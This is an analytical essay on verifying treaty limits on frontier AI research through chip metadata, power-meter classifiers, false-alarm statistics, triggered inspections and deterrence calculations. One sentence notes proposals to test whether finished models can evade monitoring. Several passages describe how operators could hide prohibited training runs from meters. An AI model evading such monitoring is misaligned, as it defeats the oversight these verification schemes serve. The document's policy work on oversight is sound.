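If better algorithms weaken a cap on training, an agreement may have to restrict the research that produces them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to verify such restrictions. Most, such as whistleblower programmes, interviews and resident auditors, do not involve chips, but five check what declared chips are doing.

| Mechanism | What the verifier needs |
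|---|---|
| Review training for new methods | Training code |
| Look for restricted research in inference | Prompts, tool use and outputs |
| Review training data for forbidden improvements | The data, or proof of what it contains |
| Monitor chip use broadly for restricted experiments | Power draw, memory use and the user's organisation |
| Run only approved models | The identity of each model |

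Only broad monitoring of chip use relies mainly on hardware metadata. Scher considers it suitable if the rule bans all new training, because a classifier then only has to distinguish training from inference. Most realistic rules would be harder to enforce this way, because an experiment on a forbidden training method and one on a permitted safety method can use the same chips for the same time and draw the same power. Readings of memory use could also help check approved models if the rule limits their size.

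Many experiments are also too small to find. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that around half required fewer than eight H100s, or about 10^21 operations, to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

The problem would get worse if AI systems took over the research. A covert project now needs rare experts, who might reveal it, but an automated one would need only chips and a capable model. Much of its work would be inference, because the model would be working through ideas and writing code. Scher therefore rates automated reviews of code and of inference content as the best ways to monitor declared organisations, and whistleblowers and intelligence work as the best ways to find covert ones.

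Metadata can do little here, as a promise by Anthropic shows. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable, although safety work may continue. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026) objects that Anthropic alone decides which work counts as safety research and that outsiders cannot check this. Metadata such as power and traffic readings would not help them, because the same model would run on the same chips for either kind of work.

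Deep access exposes information that developers want to keep private. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. An assessor chosen by a rival state would be one of the parties Anthropic wanted to keep that evidence from.

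A rule on the total amount of computing power used for research would need less. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

METR attributed 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli argues that the company would also have expanded its research compute to keep pace, and that allowing for this brings AI's share below 50%. He concludes that this favours rules restricting research compute. By his formula, cutting research compute from two-thirds of a company's computing power to 20%, as in Dean and Larsen's example, would slow progress to about 58% of its former speed if labour stayed the same.

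Such a rule would also cover work that a cap on single runs leaves out. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, experiments and other development took 82% of all chip-hours, and the final runs took 18%. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) proposes publishing how companies allocate compute, how much research AI performs, and how well people oversee AI agents. Chip-hours are relevant only to compute allocation, and someone still has to check the labels that say what the chip-hours were used for.

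### Whether large runs are still the main concern

Researchers who think metadata will soon be too coarse can cite OpenAI's models, since a cap on pre-training loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. Faisal reports that Kaplan wants to replace a single cap with tests of finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up research, and to place outside auditors in the companies. All of these require access to models or internal work. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that agreements might one day have to cover inference and later stages of training.

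Large pre-training runs still matter, however. GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than its predecessor, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025) attributed this partly to a chip shortage and reported that analysts at the research organisation Epoch AI expected growth to resume. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's figures as showing that nearly all its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from stages after pre-training, but that pre-training has improved greatly since. Better algorithms also help whoever has the most chips, because an operator that can match last year's best model with a sixth of the computation can usually build a better one with the full amount.

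A covert project can also gain only so much from small experiments. Scher notes that many ideas that work in small tests fail in large ones, so researchers have to try them on bigger clusters, which are easier to find and monitor. A project that discovered something on a few hidden chips would still want a large data centre to exploit it. Metadata from that data centre could show that a large run was under way, and a code review could show whether the run used an undeclared method.

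Each view therefore holds for a different kind of rule. Metadata should remain useful for banning runs much larger than today's and for limiting total research compute. It is already a poor basis for rules meant to keep anyone from reaching a fixed level of capability, and about a year of algorithmic progress can undo a tenfold cut in the threshold. Reinforcement learning is the hardest case for both views, because it can use many chips while most of them appear to be serving users. Developers already run it at scale, so researchers could settle much of the dispute by recording a large run and a busy inference service with the same counters and meters.

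## False alarms and access that widens after an alarm

A verifier could keep routine monitoring shallow and ask for content or code only when a reading looks suspicious. Compliant operators would then rarely have to expose their models or their users' data. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes such a regime, modelled on the chemical weapons ban, which lets states request a surprise inspection if they suspect a violation. The AI regime would combine chip readings, cloud providers' usage logs and audits of major data centres with similar inspections of suspect sites. How much privacy this saves depends on how often compliant operators set off alarms.

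### How often an alarm is right

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier has a false-alarm rate of 3.06%, so on 100,000 compliant chips it would wrongly flag about 3,060 in each 30-second window. Shavit assumed that an inspector checks 1,000 chips a year, so checking the flags from a single window would take three inspectors about a year.

When violations are rare, most flags are wrong. If 100 of the 100,000 chips are training in secret, the classifier, which detects 98.9% of training, flags about 99 of them. It also flags 3,057 compliant chips, so only about 3% of its flags are right.

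The total number of flags is more informative than any single flag. A hidden run of 10^25 operations on 3,200 of the chips would raise the expected total from 3,060 to about 6,130. If the chips' errors were independent, chance would rarely raise the total by more than about 160. But new serving software could cause the classifier to flag thousands of chips wrongly at once, so the verifier would have to find out why the total had risen.

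Kimpson and colleagues' whole-run test covers an entire building. It converts each five-minute window of power readings into a number that averages 1 at a compliant site, multiplies these numbers together and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. In theory, at most one compliant site in 1,000 will trigger an alarm, however long the verifier watches.

The share of alarms that are right is

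πd / (πd + (1 − π)a),

where π is the share of monitored periods that contain a violation (the prior), d is the detection rate and a is the false-alarm rate. In a trial on 2,000 simulated compliant days, the test raised three alarms, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.05% to 0.44%. The table uses the test's 87% detection rate for the best-hidden runs, and the upper false-alarm figure as well as the intended 0.1%.

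| Periods with a violation | Alarms that are right, at 0.1% | Alarms that are right, at 0.44% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 67% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47% | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8% | 2% |

No one has data on the true prior, and it would change as operators reacted to the monitoring. If the prior is one in 1,000, an alarm justifies a closer look but not an accusation.

Some compliant sites would set off far more alarms than these rates imply, because the meter responds to any regular rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues suggest keeping a list of harmless rhythms for each facility, as gravitational-wave researchers do for noise from their own instruments. Compiling the list requires access to the site's hardware, and an operator who knows what is on it could hide a prohibited workload by making its rhythm match a listed one.

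### A two-stage example

Suppose a verifier meters 250 sites and restarts the test every quarter. That makes 1,000 site-quarters a year. Suppose also that one of them contains a hidden run. Each alarm leads to an intrusive check, in which sealed computers re-run samples of the site's records. Assume this check finds 95% of real violations and wrongly reports a violation at 1% of compliant sites.

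The combined detection rate is the product of the two detection rates, and the false-accusation rate is the product of the two false-alarm rates. In the table, the rates for the strict cut-off come from Kimpson and colleagues, and the rates for the looser cut-off are assumptions.

| | Strict cut-off | Looser cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate of the meter | 87% | 95% |
| False alarms per compliant site-quarter | 0.1% | 1% |
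| Intrusive checks a year | 1.9 | 10.9 |
| Combined detection rate | 83% | 90% |
| False accusations per compliant site-quarter | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| False accusations across all sites | One a century | One a decade |
| Accusations that are right | 99% | 90% |

These good results depend on the two tests failing for different reasons. If whatever caused a false alarm always made the intrusive check wrongly indicate a violation too, the strict cut-off would produce one false accusation a year instead of one a century.

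A site can pass the check and still be hiding a run. With the strict cut-off, this would be true of about 4% of the sites that set off an alarm and then pass, roughly 40 times the rate among all sites. The verifier therefore has good reason to keep watching these sites closely.

Checks triggered by alarms also cannot catch a violation that the meter misses, and an operator who knows which training rhythms escape the meter could choose one of them. The verifier therefore needs some random checks as well. Checking a random 5% of the sites that raised no alarm each quarter would add about 50 checks a year and give that operator just under a 5% chance of getting caught per quarter.

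### How much detection deters cheating

A verifier may not have to catch every violation. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007), Aumann and Lindell describe a party that is willing to cheat but wants to avoid getting caught. Their cryptographic protocol lets two parties compute a result together without revealing their inputs. One party prepares several scrambled copies of the calculation, and the other opens all but one at random to check them. Two copies give a 50% chance of catching a cheat, and ten give 90%. Aumann and Lindell argue that such odds are enough in many commercial and political settings, and that achieving them takes far less computation than making cheating impossible.

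The same reasoning applies to AI chips. If G is the gain from cheating, L is the penalty and d is the chance of detection, an operator should expect to lose by cheating when dL > G. If a hidden model is worth $10 billion and the penalties, such as lost trade, come to $40 billion, d has to exceed 25%. If the operator also loses the model when caught, d has to exceed only G/(G + L), which is 20% in this example.

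The combined detection rate of 83% in the example would be enough to deter a violation if the penalty were at least about a fifth larger than the gain. If the operator had only a 5% chance of being caught by a random check, the penalty would have to be about 20 times the gain. Imposing such a penalty on a major power may be harder than detecting the violation.

The size of the penalty also depends on whether other countries believe the verifier. According to *Calling Out Cheaters*, a party that detects cheating in the basic cryptographic model cannot prove it to an outsider, such as a judge. The paper's extension gives that party a certificate it can publish. A verifier that relies on its own power sensor also cannot prove cheating to outsiders, because it could have altered the readings. Signed hashes of traffic are better evidence, since outsiders could confirm that a record the operator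 produced does not match its signed hash.

A state that expects an advanced model to give it a lasting lead may value the model more than it fears any penalty, and then even certain detection would not deter it. Monitoring can still warn other states, but only if it works quickly. Mark Daley, a professor at Canada's Western University, writes in War on the Rocks that detecting a training run after the operator has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". An alarm on the first day of a 90-day run leaves almost three months to respond, but any investigation uses up part of that time.

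### What inspectors may do after an alarm

Kimpson compares an alarm from his current monitor to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, the inspections that check whether states are diverting nuclear material. An anomaly triggers an inquiry but does not establish a violation. His results support this caution. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared work unrelated to AI. It also flagged a training program that discarded every update and so never changed the model. An alarm might also occur because an operator made an honest mistake in its declaration or had a good reason to depart from it.

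Baker and colleagues describe a series of increasingly forceful responses. The verifier first asks for an explanation, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts from both sides. If doubts remain, it investigates the suspect site more intensively, for example by sampling more of its chips or records. The International Atomic Energy Agency does something similar when it recounts a nuclear facility's entire inventory, which is slow and expensive.

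The next step is deeper access. The sealed tests could release more information, or people could read the operator's declarations, at first only the operator's own employees and later the verifier's inspectors too. In an emergency, the verifier could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation. This would stop a hidden run on those clusters, but at a high economic cost.

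Deeper access is useful only if the evidence still exists. Baker and colleagues suggest that operators might keep sensitive data for only a few days when checks find no discrepancy. That may be too short, because an inquiry could easily take longer. An alarm could automatically extend the storage period. Operators could also afford to keep everything for longer, but this would expose users' data to theft for longer.

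States would also have to agree on the number of intrusive checks. Daley recounts that by early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismic instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspections would provide reassurance, but also opportunities for spying. Daley calls both numbers political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

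The table shows how such a limit can affect the combined detection rate in the two-stage example, assuming alarms arrive at random and the verifier cannot tell which are most serious.

| Intrusive checks allowed per year | Strict cut-off | Looser cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 83% | 90% |
| Seven | 83% | 57% |
| Three | 75% | 25% |

The looser cut-off catches more hidden runs only if the verifier can follow up nearly every alarm. With only seven checks a year, false alarms use up most of them, and the stricter cut-off becomes the better choice even though it flags fewer hidden runs. Negotiators therefore need to know the false-alarm rate before they can judge how many hidden runs a given number of checks would catch.

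### Whether better detection makes agreement harder

Daley argues that improving detection can make an agreement less likely. The readings that reveal a forbidden run may also show how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power, how reliable its data centres are, or how often a laboratory runs experiments. A rival can store the readings and use better software to extract more from them years later. A cautious state will therefore share less, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Opponents of the agreement can use this doubt to demand stricter verification, which requires more access and so increases the fear of spying.

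He gives an example from the nuclear test-ban debate. Exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity could muffle its seismic signal, but how well depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a ban chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and insisted that any remaining risk was unacceptable. People could easily make similar arguments about the 13% of best-hidden runs that Kimpson and colleagues' test missed.

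A monitor can detect more without reporting more if it releases only a yes or no. In the two-stage example, one answer per site per quarter comes to 1,000 bits a year across all sites, whereas a single meter taking two readings a second produces 63 million readings a year. Detectors that raise fewer false alarms also reduce the need for intrusive checks.

Daley's own remedy is similar. He wants monitoring designed so that the operator can confirm what it collects, keeps and discloses, a property he calls filterability. But he considers filterability unproven against a hostile state. He also warns that even a series of narrow reports could reveal the pace of a laboratory's work. Filterability also would not limit what intelligence agencies could infer by combining those reports with satellite images, hiring records and other sources.

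The reply is persuasive for routine monitoring, where both sides can agree in advance on what the tests will release. It is weaker after an alarm, because deeper access may require the tests to release more, and a few kilobytes could be enough to leak an algorithm. Reducing false alarms may therefore help an agreement more than catching the last few hidden runs.

Rival states could start measuring false alarms together before they negotiate. Daley cites an international group of scientists who spent two decades developing and testing methods later used to verify the nuclear test ban. AI develops too quickly to wait that long, so he suggests short rounds of testing that also measure what information each system leaks and how soon it gives a warning.

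### Error or intent

A failed check rarely shows whether the cause was a violation, an honest mistake or faulty equipment, but known error rates can rule out some excuses. Baker and colleagues cite studies that found random memory error rates of up to about one and about thirty per billion device-hours. At the higher rate, a site with 100,000 chips, which run for a total of 876 million hours a year, would have at most about 26 such errors annually. A verifier that re-runs a tiny sample of the site's work should almost never encounter one, so an operator that repeatedly blames random memory errors would not be credible. But these figures do not cover defective processors. Repeating a check can expose a fault in the checking computers, but if the fault occurred in the operator's original run, the record will fail every time.

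Repeated alarms at the same site are also unlikely to be random. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per quarter, a compliant site has about a six-in-a-million chance of setting off alarms in two quarters of the same year. Something about the site is probably causing them, though it may be as innocent as a regular batch job. One thorough investigation could find the cause and prevent further alarms.

An operator could hide violations by keeping them within the number of unexplained failures that the agreement tolerates. It could also benefit from a large number of false alarms. With the strict cut-off and a limit of seven checks a year, ten extra false alarms would reduce the combined detection rate from 83% to 48%. To discourage this, Baker and colleagues suggest imposing part of the penalty for ambiguous violations, or the full penalty with some probability. They also note that the cost of focused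 investigations gives operators a reason to avoid causing them. An agreement could also lift the annual limit on checks for sites with unusually many alarms.

A verifier might be tempted to invent alarms, because each one gives it access to a site. Frequent abuse would be easy to notice. In the strict example, chance alone would produce ten or more alarms in a year less than once in 30,000 years. But one false alarm a year is normal, so a single invented alarm at a military data centre would not look suspicious.

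To guard against this, the two sides could agree on the detector and its cut-off in advance, and the operator could receive a copy of the readings to check whether they justify the alarm. The operator could also install its own meter beside the verifier's, in case the verifier's readings are false. Daley proposes that a jointly governed technical body assess the evidence and request access, so that a rival government could not open a site on its own authority. The agreement could also limit access to what the alarm concerns. If a power meter picks up a suspicious rhythm over one weekend, inspectors could examine that weekend's records without opening the rest of the archive.
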